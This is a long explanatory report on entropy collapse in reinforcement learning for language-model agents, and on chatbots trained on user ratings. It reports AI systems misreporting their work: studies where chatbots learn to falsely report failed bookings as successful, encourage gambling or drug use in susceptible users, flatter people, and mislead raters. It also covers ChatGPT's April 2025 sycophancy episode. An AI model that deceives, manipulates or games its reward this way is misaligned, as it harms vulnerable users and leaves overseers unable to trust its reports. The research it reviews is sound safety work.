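Li, Im and Li (2026), in *Cyclical Entropy Eruption*, describe repeated cycles of entropy in agents trained in ALFWorld and in WebShop, a simulated online shop. Entropy first fell as the agents learned the required format for their actions, then rose sharply and fell again, and the pattern later repeated. The researchers attribute the rise to the model representing successful and failed attempts in very similar ways. When training makes a failed attempt less likely, it also makes similar successful ones less likely, and probability spreads to other outputs. The agent's attempts then become more varied, which reduces this interference and lets training favour successful attempts again. As successful attempts come to dominate, the attempts grow more alike and the cycle restarts.

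The extra variety was often useless. During the surges, agents repeated sentences and chose product features that did not appear on the web page, and some of these habits lasted into later cycles. A travel assistant with rising entropy might likewise be inventing flights instead of asking better questions.

Li and colleagues reduced the problem by training the model to represent successful and failed attempts more differently. For a 7-billion-parameter model trained with GRPO, success rose by about 3 percentage points in each environment. In one case, the change raised success from 0% to 79.69% for a Llama model whose training had collapsed. This larger gain shows how much stable training can matter, but 3 points is a better estimate of the gain when ordinary training already works.

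### Paying the policy to stay varied

The most common remedy adds an entropy bonus to the training objective:

expected return + β × entropy

The coefficient β sets how much the objective rewards variety. In the travel example, asking is better by 0.4, and the best policy under this objective asks with odds of e^(0.4/β) to 1. The assistant eventually asks 98% of the time if β is 0.1, but only 73% of the time if β is 0.4, because the larger bonus makes it worthwhile to keep giving the worse reply sometimes. A designer who wants exploration early but good decisions later therefore has reason to lower β during training.

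Entropy bonuses cause a further problem in language models, because entropy does not distinguish sensible alternatives from nonsense. An even choice between two sensible tokens has an entropy of 0.69 nats. A choice that puts 95% of the probability on one token and spreads the other 5% evenly over 50,000 mostly irrelevant ones has an entropy of 0.74 nats. The second policy receives the larger bonus, but a reply of 150 tokens would contain seven or eight random ones on average.

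Verma tried several ways to stabilise the search agent:

| Version | Entropy control | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | Entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 |
| 2 | Large entropy bonus | Entropy rose until the output became noise |
| 3 | Smaller entropy bonus | Entropy did not stabilise |
| 4 | Looser limit on increases in token probability | Entropy collapsed later |
| 5 | Limits on the updates that reduce entropy most | Entropy settled slowly from 0.73 towards 0.64 |

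Verma concludes that a fixed bonus has no stable setting, because the pressure on entropy changes during training. This may hold for that agent, but not in general. In *ReFoCUS* (2025), which trained a model to select useful frames from videos, a constant β of 0.001 prevented an early collapse. The same value did not prevent the Echo Trap in the RAGEN experiments, so the right value evidently depends on the task. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes a version that adjusts the bonus to keep entropy above a chosen minimum.

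Versions 4 and 5 changed the update instead of the reward. In PPO and GRPO, a single update gains nothing more from moving a token's probability past an upper or lower limit, often 1.2 and 0.8 times its old value. The upper limit holds back rare tokens, because a token with a probability of 1% can rise only to about 1.2%, while one at 80% can rise to 96%. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) shows that the upper limit lowers entropy even when rewards are random, and that the lower limit raises it. Version 4 raised the upper limit so that the probability of rare tokens could increase further.

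Version 5 added Clip-Cov, a method from Cui and colleagues that skips the update for a small share of tokens whose high probability and high return reduce entropy the most. Verma's agent first scored 66.7% on a test of only about 36 general-knowledge questions. Two later tests with 500 questions gave 55.6% and 44.0%, so the logs are better evidence that entropy was stable than that the answers were good.

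In the documentation of verl, a library for training language models, the *Recipe* for Cui and colleagues' methods reports average gains over GRPO of 2.0% with a 7-billion-parameter model and 6.4% with a 32-billion-parameter one. But Clip-Cov, one of these methods, does not prevent every collapse. In *Not All Entropy Is Equal*, a model trained with it solved 60.8% of maths problems at step 3,600 but 0.2% at step 4,000, by which point its answers were running into the length limit.

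### Smoothing and rollback

Xu and colleagues combined an entropy bonus with a second term, a penalty on tokens whose entropy fell outside a band around the average from all earlier training steps. For example, if the average is 0.6 and the band runs from 80% to 120% of it (0.48 to 0.72), a token with an entropy of 0.5 receives no penalty. Tokens at 0.3 and 0.9 both receive a penalty of 0.18, the distance to the nearer edge. The penalty therefore discourages both surges and collapses in entropy, whereas a bonus discourages only collapses.

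On ScienceWorld, the method raised PPO's average success rate from 38.4% to 96.8%, but GRPO's only from 81.6% to 83.8%. On familiar ALFWorld tasks, PPO's average rose by about one percentage point, while the paper's other measure of success fell from 95.8% to 85.4%. Smoothing seems most useful when training is badly unstable. The penalty is based on past entropy, so if the assistant produced varied nonsense early in training, the penalty would tend to preserve that level of variety.

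Rollback is used only after training has gone wrong. In *Long-MDR*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a 9-billion-parameter research agent that could use tools for up to 75 turns. Their rule detects a collapse when entropy falls sharply while reward stays flat for several checks in a row. Training then resumes from a checkpoint, a copy of the model saved before the fall. In their main run, they went back to step 20, set the entropy bonus to 0.005 and lowered the learning rate by a quarter. Entropy recovered, and the agent scored higher than it had when training had continued without a rollback.

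The researchers changed the bonus and the learning rate together, so this comparison does not show which of them helped. Rollback also discards completed training steps. Each step used 512 attempts, and producing them alone took an average of 25 minutes from step 6 onwards. With rollback, however, the bonus does not interfere with early training, when the agent still explores a lot. Smoothing acts throughout training and may prevent the wasted steps, but it can also slow a useful fall in entropy.

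None of these remedies determines which alternatives survive. Wang and colleagues tested this for conversation using incomplete maths problems. Ordinary training reduced entropy to about 0.1, while their method, which rewards a model for not answering when information is missing, kept it around 0.3. Several methods designed only to preserve entropy, including Clip-Cov, did not match their method's results in conversations over several turns. If an assistant stops asking questions because the reward undervalues them, correcting the reward is likely to help more than encouraging variety in general.

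### When a fall is harmless

Entropy should fall as a system learns. A travel assistant that starts by choosing at random between a correct and an incorrect date format should end up with almost no entropy in that choice. In RAGEN, entropy declined steadily during successful training. Verma describes runs with a larger model in which entropy fell to between 0.05 and 0.08. In one of them, scores on separate test problems were still rising, so a rule that stopped training at low entropy would have ended a successful run.

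According to *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play* (2025), an assistant that incurs a fixed penalty for each clarifying question should ask when doing so raises expected accuracy by more than the penalty. If a traveller writes "Portland, Maine", asking which Portland gains nothing, and the assistant should stop doing it. If the traveller writes only "Portland", asking adds 0.8 to the later reward and subtracts 0.4 now. A fall in the average rate of asking across both kinds of request could mean that the assistant has dropped useless questions, useful ones or both.

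A narrower policy can also solve problems that the original model could not. In *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) gave models many attempts at tasks such as writing code, querying databases and playing the grid game Frozen Lake. The trained models continued to solve more tasks than the originals as the number of attempts grew. If training had only removed options, the original models should have caught up with enough attempts.

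But the trained models needed enough turns to recover from mistakes. In ordinary situations, they chose the better next action 46.8% of the time in coding and 42.8% on Frozen Lake. After a mistake, they chose it in about two thirds of cases. The ability to recover is useful in a game, but a traveller may leave before the assistant recovers, and some mistakes, such as buying a non-refundable ticket, cannot be undone. Zhu and colleagues give a similar warning about financial and database operations.

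Falling entropy is probably harmless if performance on new tasks keeps improving and rewards still vary between attempts at difficult tasks. However, both can be true even if the policy abandoned a valuable action early. The only direct check is to try that action again from time to time.

### Little evidence from real conversations

Most of the evidence on exploration decay comes from games, maths, search and tool use, where attempts are easy to run and rewards are clear. Wang and colleagues measured entropy in conversational settings, but with simulated users.

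*Controllable Spoken Dialogue Generation* (2026) describes a system closer to actual use, for schoolchildren learning English. It reports that GRPO made replies increasingly similar, both across attempts and from turn to turn, and that this made the system worse to talk to. Its examples illustrate the repetition but don't show how much it affected the children's experience or learning.

Published measurements of policy entropy during training on live conversations are hard to find. Training with people could make the loss of exploration less or more severe than it is in games. People's varied answers expose a system to more situations than a simulator does, even if its own behaviour is narrow. But their feedback is noisier, and because each conversation involves a different traveller, it is harder to tell whether a better result came from the system's question or from the traveller.

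### What exploration costs real users

A bad reply that an assistant tries while exploring wastes computing time if the user is simulated, but wastes a real person's time or does them worse harm. Most of the benefit of exploring with real people goes to later users.

Suppose a travel service has 10,000 conversations and makes its assistant ask a question instead of answering in 5% of them. If asking earns 0.4 less reward than answering, the service loses a total of 200 in reward over those 500 conversations. If asking earns 0.4 more but the assistant has stopped doing it, the service loses 4,000 over all 10,000, although no single traveller will notice the loss.

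A simple choice like this needs little exploration. With the success rates in the earlier example, about 41 questions are enough to estimate the difference in return with a typical error of 0.1. If the system asks the question 5% of the time, collecting them takes about 820 conversations. Testing a strategy of three questions in a row this way takes many more. If each question has a 5% chance, 41 examples of the strategy take about 330,000 conversations. If the designer instead assigns the whole strategy to 1% of conversations, they take about 4,100, so planned exploration can teach more while affecting fewer people.

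The designer can also decide which actions are acceptable to try, as the designers of NJFun and YouTube's recommender did. A travel assistant could experiment with whether to ask a question, but always get permission before spending money. These limits matter even more for a companion chatbot. If it tries unusual replies at random, some of them will reach people who are lonely or in distress, and a cruel reply can hurt one of those people even if the average harm is low.

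Excluding vulnerable users from exploration protects them from experiments, but the system then learns less about how to help them. Simulated users can fill part of this gap, with the weaknesses already described. Volunteers who know they are testing a system could also help, as could small trials in which a person reviews the replies before they go out. Telling users about the experiment and letting them decline would respect their choice, though those who agree may differ from those who do not.

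Exploration carries a further risk when the reward is poor, because an assistant that tries more varied replies is more likely to find one that raises the reward without helping the user. For example, a companion app rewarded for long conversations will probably learn that guilt keeps people talking if it tries enough different farewells, but it may never learn this if it always says goodbye politely.

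## Chatbots trained on simulated thumbs-up ratings

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested whether a chatbot learns to manipulate users when its reward is their approval. They called such manipulation *feedback gaming*, meaning reward hacking by influencing the person who gives the feedback. They avoided the older term "feedback tampering" because it suggests a deeper and more lasting change in the person, such as the changes in taste a recommender system might cause. A chatbot can game feedback just by telling people what they want to hear.

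Companies have good reasons to train on users' ratings, since they cost nothing to collect and satisfied users bring in money. But a user normally sees one reply and presses thumbs up or thumbs down, while standard RLHF needs comparisons between two replies to the same prompt. Williams and colleagues therefore used a method that learns from single ratings.

### Turning ratings into training data

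The state was the transcript, and in some settings it also included notes about the user like those in a chatbot's memory feature. Each action was a whole reply. The chatbot was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training. Another language model played the user and rated each reply from 1 to 10. The researchers averaged its possible ratings, weighted by their probabilities, so a 60% chance of an 8 and a 40% chance of a 9 counted as 8.4.

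Training repeated four steps:

1. The current chatbot holds a new batch of conversations, each from a different starting situation.
2. The simulated user rates every reply, and the average becomes the conversation's score.
3. The top sixteenth of conversations count as thumbs up and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs down. The rest play no part in training.
4. Training makes the replies in the first group more likely and those in the second less likely. The new chatbot then starts the next round.

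Out of every 160 conversations, ten get a thumbs up and ten get a thumbs down. The researchers used this ranking because the models playing users were very bad at giving occasional ratings when asked for them directly.

The fourth step used Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO), named after the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. DPO, the method behind CollabLLM's best version, needs a better and a worse reply to the same transcript. KTO needs only one reply and a label. Let r = log(π(a | s) / π₀(a | s)), which measures how much more likely the reply has become than under the reference copy of the model. Leaving out a weight that balances the two groups, the loss is

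thumbs up: 1 − σ( β (r − z) )

thumbs down: 1 − σ( β (z − r) )

Here z estimates how far the model has drifted from the reference copy overall. Training lowers the loss by raising r above z for replies with a thumbs up and pushing it below z for the others.

Every reply in a chosen conversation gets the same label, which is crude credit assignment, but these conversations had only one or two replies from the chatbot. The chatbot explored only through random sampling. In early trials, the researchers had it imitate its highest-rated conversations instead of using KTO. This produced similar results, but more slowly and less reliably, so the behaviour is unlikely to be specific to KTO.

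### What the chatbots learned in four settings

| Setting | Starting situations | Chatbot replies per conversation | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | 76,800 | 1 | To encourage habits such as gambling or drug use |
| Booking | 12,800 | 2 | To hide the fact that a booking had failed |
| Advice on risky acts | 25,600 | 2 | To leave out the risks |
| Politics | 12,800 | 1 | To agree strongly with the user |

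Before training, the chatbot behaved acceptably except in some of its advice on risky acts. Harmful replies appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme as training went on.

In therapy talk, users described one of 12 kinds of problem and wanted approval for carrying on. One simulated user, a pharmacist with a gambling habit, was thinking of stealing medicine from work to pay for lottery tickets. The trained chatbot called the plan clever. In a later version of the experiment, the share of harmful replies to susceptible users reached about 100% on the most dangerous topics. For milder topics such as overspending, the share depended on whether the judge, GPT-4o-mini, was told that the user was gullible, because it counted encouragement as harmful only in that case.

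The booking tool failed every time, but users couldn't see this. They tended to give low ratings when the chatbot mentioned an error, so it learned not to mention errors. Sometimes it falsely reported that the booking had succeeded. At other times it kept asking for details as if nothing had happened, or raised doubts about the trip, for example by asking whether the user really wanted to go to New York in such weather.

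In the third setting, users were unsure whether to try something risky for the first time, such as online bingo. A second model estimated how likely the user was to go ahead after the chatbot's first reply. Users who went ahead had a good experience and tended to rate the next reply higher. The chatbot could therefore raise its later reward by changing what the user did, and it learned to make users much more likely to take the risk.

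The chatbot agreed with users a great deal about politics even before training, and training made it agree more. According to the researchers, only one of the four political groups received especially problematic replies.

Some habits carried over between settings. The chatbot trained to advise on risky acts also lied consistently about bookings, although it had never trained on them.

Williams and colleagues also asked a trained therapy chatbot to write out its reasoning before replying. In one deliberately extreme case, according to the notes, thousands of doctors were certain the user would die after taking a particular drug. The chatbot recommended the drug in 19 of 20 attempts, and in one it reasoned that "the doctors are wrong, and I am right". It usually justified harmful advice as good for the user, which the researchers call motivated reasoning. They caution that written reasoning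 may not reflect how a model reaches its answer, and their instructions pushed the chatbot to keep questioning its motives.

### One susceptible user in fifty

Not everyone seeking help would reward bad advice, so the researchers made only some therapy users susceptible to it and had the others prefer responsible replies. Even when only 2% were susceptible, the chatbot learned to give them harmful replies while treating the rest properly.

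Suppose ratings run from 0 to 1 and 2% of users are susceptible. A harmful reply raises a susceptible user's rating from 0.2 to 0.9 and lowers anyone else's from 0.8 to 0.1. If the chatbot gives harmful replies to everyone, its average rating falls from 0.788 to 0.116. If it gives them only to susceptible users, the average rises by 0.02 × 0.7 = 0.014, to 0.802. A developer might not notice such a small change, but the training signal in a conversation with a susceptible user is still the full 0.7. The chatbot needs more data to learn from these conversations because they are rare, but each one favours harmful replies as strongly as it would if they were common.

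Training on extreme ratings can magnify a small group's influence. If 2% of users give the highest ratings and only the top 6.25% of conversations count as thumbs up, that 2% can supply 32% of the positive examples.

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, a post with the same title as the paper, argues that the number of susceptible users matters more than their share. A language model can learn about Paris even though Paris makes up far less than 5% of its training text. If 2% of users were susceptible, a service with 10 million users would have 200,000 of them. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) found that even a single user, deliberately using only prompts and votes, could cause lasting changes in a model that affected everyone, including making it adopt false facts.

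To target susceptible users, the chatbot has to recognise them. This was easy in the main experiment, because the notes implied that susceptible users were gullible and others independent. The researchers also tried other clues, with half the users susceptible. When the only difference was that susceptible users liked red and the others liked blue, the chatbot learned to target the susceptible users even faster, possibly because the word "gullible" had made it more careful at first. When the clues were subtle, it had difficulty telling users apart in conversations with one reply but did so easily in conversations with two.

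In the hardest version, both groups began with identical messages, so the chatbot had to find out during the conversation who was susceptible. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with susceptible users and 20% of those with others. This would not work well if only 2% of users were susceptible, because only 0.015/(0.015 + 0.196), or 7%, of the users it treated as susceptible really would be. With the ratings above, a harmful reply raises the expected rating only if the user is more likely than not to be susceptible. When 2% of users are susceptible, the chatbot therefore needs a clue that is more than 49 times as common among them as among others. The 2% result depends on such strong clues, but an assistant that remembers months of personal conversations may have them.

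### Tests and safeguards that missed the problem

The researchers ran three standard tests on the trained chatbots. Two measured sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or flatter the user. In one of these, the chatbots answered 1,070 quiz questions, with and without the user's opinion in the prompt. In the other, they gave feedback on 210 arguments, poems and solutions to maths problems. The third test measured toxic language in their completions of 400 unfinished sentences.

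Test scores often barely changed. The therapy chatbot trained with users of whom 2% were susceptible scored the same as the original model. This is unsurprising, since the tests contain none of the cues that trigger its harmful replies. The chatbot that gave risky advice even scored lower for sycophancy than before training. A developer would be more likely to find the problem by reading conversations that resemble the training data, especially the highly rated ones.

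Newer studies test for manipulation more directly. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) reports experiments on public policy, finance and health with people in the United States, Britain and India. The experiments measured how often a model used manipulative tactics and whether people's beliefs and decisions changed. These measures are closer to the harm in question, but a chatbot that manipulates one person in fifty could still look safe if the participants gave it few of the cues that trigger the manipulation.

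Williams and colleagues tried two kinds of safeguard. Adding safety examples to the training data improved scores on the standard tests but did little to reduce the harm, even when those examples made up most of the data. Using another language model to filter out harmful conversations reduced the harm in some settings. In the booking setting, filtering stopped the chatbot from falsely reporting success, but the chatbot learned to discourage people from booking instead, which is harder to detect.

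### Would a longer horizon make it worse?

Feedback gaming doesn't need a long horizon. In therapy talk and politics, training counted only the rating of a single reply.

A longer horizon leaves more time for the later gains from influencing a user to exceed the reward lost at first, as in the earlier example of shifting viewers' tastes. Carroll and colleagues (2024) add that it allows strategies that take several steps. For example, a chatbot might give a reply that gets a lower rating but makes the user dependent on the chatbot, then receive higher ratings for every later reply.

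A lie about a booking, like clickbait, can instead earn less over a longer horizon. Suppose the user rates the lie 9, then discovers that there is no ticket and rates the next reply 1. An honest report of the error gets a 4, followed by an 8 when the chatbot finds another flight. The lie earns more over one reply, 9 against 4, but honesty earns more over two, 12 against 10. *Position* (2026), which argues for optimising language models for well-being, discusses cases like this, where training on immediate approval favours validation over replies that help later. So a longer horizon can discourage a trick that the user will soon discover, but it can encourage one that the user comes to like or never notices.

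Williams and colleagues tried horizons of up to ten steps, but training was too unstable for the longer horizons to produce significantly more harm than horizons of one or two. They attribute this to the training method and expect manipulation to become more effective as long-horizon methods improve. That may be right, but these runs don't support it and are at most weak evidence against it.

*Need-Aware Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Emotionally Intelligent LLM Agents* (2026) helps to explain the instability. It describes a chatbot trained, like CollabLLM, by simulating what happens after each reply. Simulating two turns ahead worked best. Going further added noise from later replies and made credit assignment less stable. Scoring individual replies this way also worked better than giving every reply in a conversation the same credit, as the KTO loop does.

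Studies with better methods have not yet settled the dispute. Baldo and colleagues found that reward hacking continued when they trained their counselling chatbot on longer conversations, but they did not measure whether it manipulated the simulated patient. *LH-Deception* (2025) tested 11 leading models in long simulated working relationships and found more deception when events put the models under pressure. However, it varied the models' situation, not their training horizon.

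Training over a long horizon can also make a model more honest if the reward includes honesty. *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (2025) trains a model with PPO on the outcome of a whole conversation, minus a penalty for deceiving the other party. The penalty's reliability depends on how well the judge detects deception, which the filters in the booking experiment had trouble doing.

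*MONA* (2025) takes the opposite approach. It trains each action only on its immediate reward, which includes an overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be later. The overseer judges this before seeing what happens, so later rewards can't reinforce an action that set up a trick. For a chatbot, this removes the incentive to make users dependent to get higher ratings later. It would not stop the therapy chatbot from flattering people if the users were the overseers, because each flattering reply earned its reward at once.

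A clean test would use a stable training method to train copies of the same model on the same ratings over one, two, five and ten replies, then compare how often each copy manipulated people. No one appears to have published such an experiment.

### Would real people give such ratings?

Williams and colleagues told the simulated users what to like. In the instructions for conversations about overspending, they wrote that a susceptible user "would like the chatbot to affirm their decision to overspend". The experiment therefore tests whether a chatbot will learn to find and exploit such a preference, but does not measure how many people have it.

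The researchers accept that their ratings do not represent users in general. They reply that a small minority of such users is enough, and that some people plausibly do reward agreement or rate a reply before its harm becomes clear. They did not train on real people because repeatedly releasing new versions would have been costly and, in some of these settings, possibly unethical. They also note that the best-known cases of chatbots encouraging vulnerable people to do serious harm came from companies that optimised some form of user feedback, including Chai, but a few cases can't establish that the training was the cause.

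Real ratings give the argument some support. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of Claude, Anthropic's assistant. Users tended to give favourable ratings, at least in the short term, to conversations with "disempowerment potential", meaning a risk of distorting the user's beliefs, values or actions. However, each rating covered a whole conversation, and there is no way to know whether the same users would have liked a more careful reply even better.

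Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained on real reactions at Meta. Users of the Meta AI chatbot can put a heart on a reply, and about one reply in 1,000 gets one. The researchers trained a reward model to predict hearts, then trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on a mixture of rewards for hearts, helpfulness and safety. They tested three versions on live users, with at least a million prompts for each:

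| Weight on hearts (helpfulness 0.7, safety 0.3) | Change in the rate of hearts |
|---|---|
| 0 | – |
| 0.1 | +9.7% |
| 0.3 | +28% |

Scores for helpfulness and safety fell in both versions trained for hearts, and helpfulness fell further at the higher weight. The chatbot became more cheerful, and when the researchers optimised too hard for hearts, it began ending replies with lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!" People often use hearts to close a conversation warmly, so saying goodbye is an easy way to earn one. The reward model also sometimes gave lower scores to justified refusals.

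This is a mild form of feedback gaming with real ratings. The study did not look for targeted manipulation, and the other two rewards limited the optimisation for hearts. ChatGPT's April 2025 update used a similar signal with many more users.

### Human raters and answers they could not check

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested a related risk with people, that ordinary RLHF might make a model better at seeming right without making it better at being right. In one task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long text and argued for its choice, and in the other it wrote a program. They trained 7-billion-parameter models with PPO. For the reading task, they used either a general reward model based on people's preferences or one made for the task. For programming, the reward depended on passing the two simplest tests,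 which resembled the checks people made themselves.

They then had 35 experienced readers and 10 programming students judge answers from before and after training, without knowing which were which. Readers had three minutes for each answer, and programmers had ten. Correctness barely changed, but people approved of more answers:

| Task and reward | Rise in approval (points) | Judgements that were wrong | Wrong answers people accepted |
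|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general reward model | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The trained reading model invented more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read, and its faulty programs could pass all the tests people wrote for them. People spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the original's, so carelessness doesn't explain the result.

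Williams and colleagues cited this study in support of their own. They reasoned that paid raters should be harder to game than users, because a model normally has no information about the rater and can't adapt to that person's weaknesses.

One of them later helped undermine that support. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) found that the training software had cut the texts so short that 86% to 88% of examples lacked the information needed to answer the question. The reward model never saw the text. The language model therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly, but it could still earn reward with a persuasive argument. When they repeated the training with the general reward model, a newer Llama model and the full text, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% and the reward hacking disappeared.

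The hacking also disappeared when they kept the newer model but cut the texts again, although accuracy stayed close to chance. So the missing text explains why the model could not learn to answer correctly, but other changes may explain why the hacking stopped. They repeated only one of the three set-ups and did not test the new model on people. For the programming tasks, the software had also cut about a third of the problem descriptions, but they did not retrain that model.

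A longer version of the critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF* (2025), includes a reply from Wen and colleagues. They say that many developers cut texts to save computation, and that a reward model without the text represents a busy person who can't check a long document. The second point is partly convincing, because people do approve answers they haven't checked. But a case where the model has read the text and the rater has only skimmed it is different from one where neither was given the text.

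The human results still show that these models misled people more often after training. They are weak evidence that ordinary RLHF has this effect, because accuracy rose when the model and the reward model both had access to the facts. The case of a user who can't see that a booking has failed is closer to Wen and colleagues' original set-up. The therapy chatbot differs because it could distinguish good advice from bad and gave bad advice to the people who rewarded it.

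### Small models and tempting settings

To check that their results did not depend on one model, Williams and colleagues repeated the training with Gemma 2 models of 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters. Problematic behaviour rose significantly in these too. All four models date from 2024 and are small by present standards. A larger model might be better at recognising susceptible users, but better safety training might make it less likely to try a harmful reply. The researchers argue that the incentive for problematic behaviour comes from the ratings, so a stronger training method should exploit it more effectively. That is a reason to repeat the experiment with current models, whose safety training may be harder to undo.

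They also designed the settings so that bad behaviour could earn high ratings. No real booking tool fails every time, and few people have a good experience whenever they take a foolish risk. Some error messages in the booking setting included an instruction not to suggest buying tickets after an error, which may have nudged the chatbot towards talking users out of their plans. The researchers reply that they wanted to find out whether such behaviour can emerge in plausible situations, not to estimate how often it does.

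As with susceptible users, the number of failed bookings may matter more than the proportion. A tool that fails once in 100 attempts fails 10,000 times in a million bookings, and each failure is a chance for the chatbot to learn that falsely reporting success earns a better rating than apologising. Unlike the simulated users, real customers eventually find out that they have no ticket, and a company that links their complaints to the original conversations can correct the reward.

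## ChatGPT's April 2025 update and the problem of rating advice too early

In April 2025, OpenAI released a version of ChatGPT trained partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It flattered people and encouraged them in bad ideas, and OpenAI began withdrawing it within days. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* cites a report of a user who said they had stopped taking medication and were hearing radio signals through the walls. ChatGPT answered, "I'm proud of you for speaking your truth so clearly and powerfully."

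OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened. In training, the state is the conversation so far, each action is a whole reply, and the horizon appears to be that one reply. The reward combines weighted signals for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the reply. The April update to GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model, added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also changed the chatbot's memory and added more recent data.

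The new version did well in offline tests, which use fixed sets of prompts, and the small number of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour was slightly off, but their main concern was its tone and style. None of OpenAI's release tests measured sycophancy. The company had to weigh the good test results against a few testers' unease, and it released the update because users had liked it.

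OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, it had decided that the model was not behaving as intended, and it changed the instructions that ChatGPT receives before every conversation. On Monday 28 April, OpenAI began restoring an earlier version, which took about a day.

### What OpenAI knew and what it only believed

OpenAI stated some parts of this explanation much more firmly than others:

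| Claim | How OpenAI put it |
|---|---|
| The update added a reward based on thumbs ratings | As a fact |
| Offline and A/B tests looked good, and no release test measured sycophancy | As a fact |
| Together, the changes weakened the main reward, which had kept sycophancy in check | As a belief |
| User feedback amplified the shift towards agreement | As likely |
| Each of the changes contributed | As a possibility, in an early assessment |
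| Memory makes sycophancy worse | As true in some cases, with no evidence of a broad effect |

OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published earlier the same week, was more definite and blamed the company for having "focused too much on short-term feedback". A direct check would be to retrain the same model without the thumbs reward and compare the two versions, but OpenAI reported no such comparison.

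The thumbs reward may explain why the April version was worse, but it was probably not the only cause, because ChatGPT was flattering people before OpenAI added it. Schechner, Jin and Hagey (2025) reported in the *Wall Street Journal* article *Sam Altman's Sprint to Correct OpenAI's Direction and Fend Off Google* that OpenAI had already trained GPT-4o on users' choices between pairs of replies, which ChatGPT collected millions of times a day. After the April release, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too sycophantic. Those included the March version, which OpenAI restored when it withdrew the April one.

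### How a change of weights reverses the winner

OpenAI did not publish the weights it gave each reward, but a made-up example shows how its explanation could work. A user asks about a business plan with a serious flaw. A candid reply scores 0.8 on the main reward and 0.3 on the thumbs reward, while a flattering reply scores 0.6 and 0.9. The weights on the two rewards add up to 1.

| Weight on thumbs | Candid reply | Flattering reply |
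|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 0.1 | 0.75 | 0.63 |
| 0.2 | 0.70 | 0.66 |
| 0.25 | 0.675 | 0.675 |
| 0.3 | 0.65 | 0.69 |

When the thumbs reward has a weight of 0.3 and the main reward 0.7, training favours flattery, even though the main reward is higher for the candid reply. This happens because the thumbs reward differs by 0.6 between the two replies, while the main reward differs by only 0.2. Developers who look only at the weights can therefore underestimate a new signal's influence.

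The main reward can also lose influence even if nobody lowers its weight. Suppose it keeps a weight of 1, and the developers add two new signals that each have a weight of 0.2 and score the replies as the thumbs reward does. With only one of the new signals added, the candid reply scores 0.86 and the flattering reply 0.78. With both added, the flattering reply scores higher, at 0.96 to 0.92. Developers who test each signal separately will therefore miss the problem. Something similar may have happened at OpenAI, which had tested many of its changes individually and found that each looked beneficial.

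### Daily return rates as a measure of success

Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for their *New York Times* article *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*. They reported that by April 2025 the share of users who returned daily or weekly had become an important measure of success at the company.

OpenAI's engineers had made many candidates for the April update and kept the few that scored highest on tests of intelligence and safety. In A/B tests, users preferred the replies of one candidate, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily, according to four employees. OpenAI released HH even though the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone objected that it was too eager to validate people and to keep conversations going.

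A return rate measures later behaviour than a thumbs rating does, but it did not reveal the problem. Someone whose business idea was lavishly praised may well come back the next morning to work on it, long before the idea fails. Hill and Valentino-DeVries do not report that return rates were part of the training reward. But a company that picks the version with the best return rate still selects for whatever brings people back, as could happen with recommenders chosen by A/B test. HH may also have brought people back for good reasons, since it had done well on the tests of intelligence.

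ChatGPT's most vocal users complained immediately after the release. This is consistent with the A/B test. Most users may have enjoyed the new version while a minority found it absurd, and an average would show only that it was popular.

The reporters also found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. These cases are a reason to take seriously the danger of a chatbot validating vulnerable users, but they can't show what the thumbs reward did, because HH was the default for only a few days and some of the conversations began before its release.

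### What OpenAI changed afterwards

OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy to its release process, let behaviour problems block a release even when A/B tests look good, and try some updates on volunteers first. It also planned to give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. OpenAI's *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025) reported that the company had changed how it used feedback and was improving its measures of long-term usefulness. The company also added reminders to take a break during long sessions. It said it cared less about time spent than about whether people had done what they came for, but still paid attention to whether they returned daily, weekly or monthly.

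OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the company scored replies for sycophancy and used the score as part of the reward when training GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o as the default that month. On an offline test where lower is better, the score fell from 0.145 for GPT-4o to 0.052 for the main GPT-5 model. In early tests on live traffic, sycophantic replies became 69% less common for free users and 75% less common for paying users. If similar graders produced the reward and the test results, some of the improvement may have come from the model learning what the graders look for. The method also targets a symptom that OpenAI already knew about, and it does not change when users rate replies.

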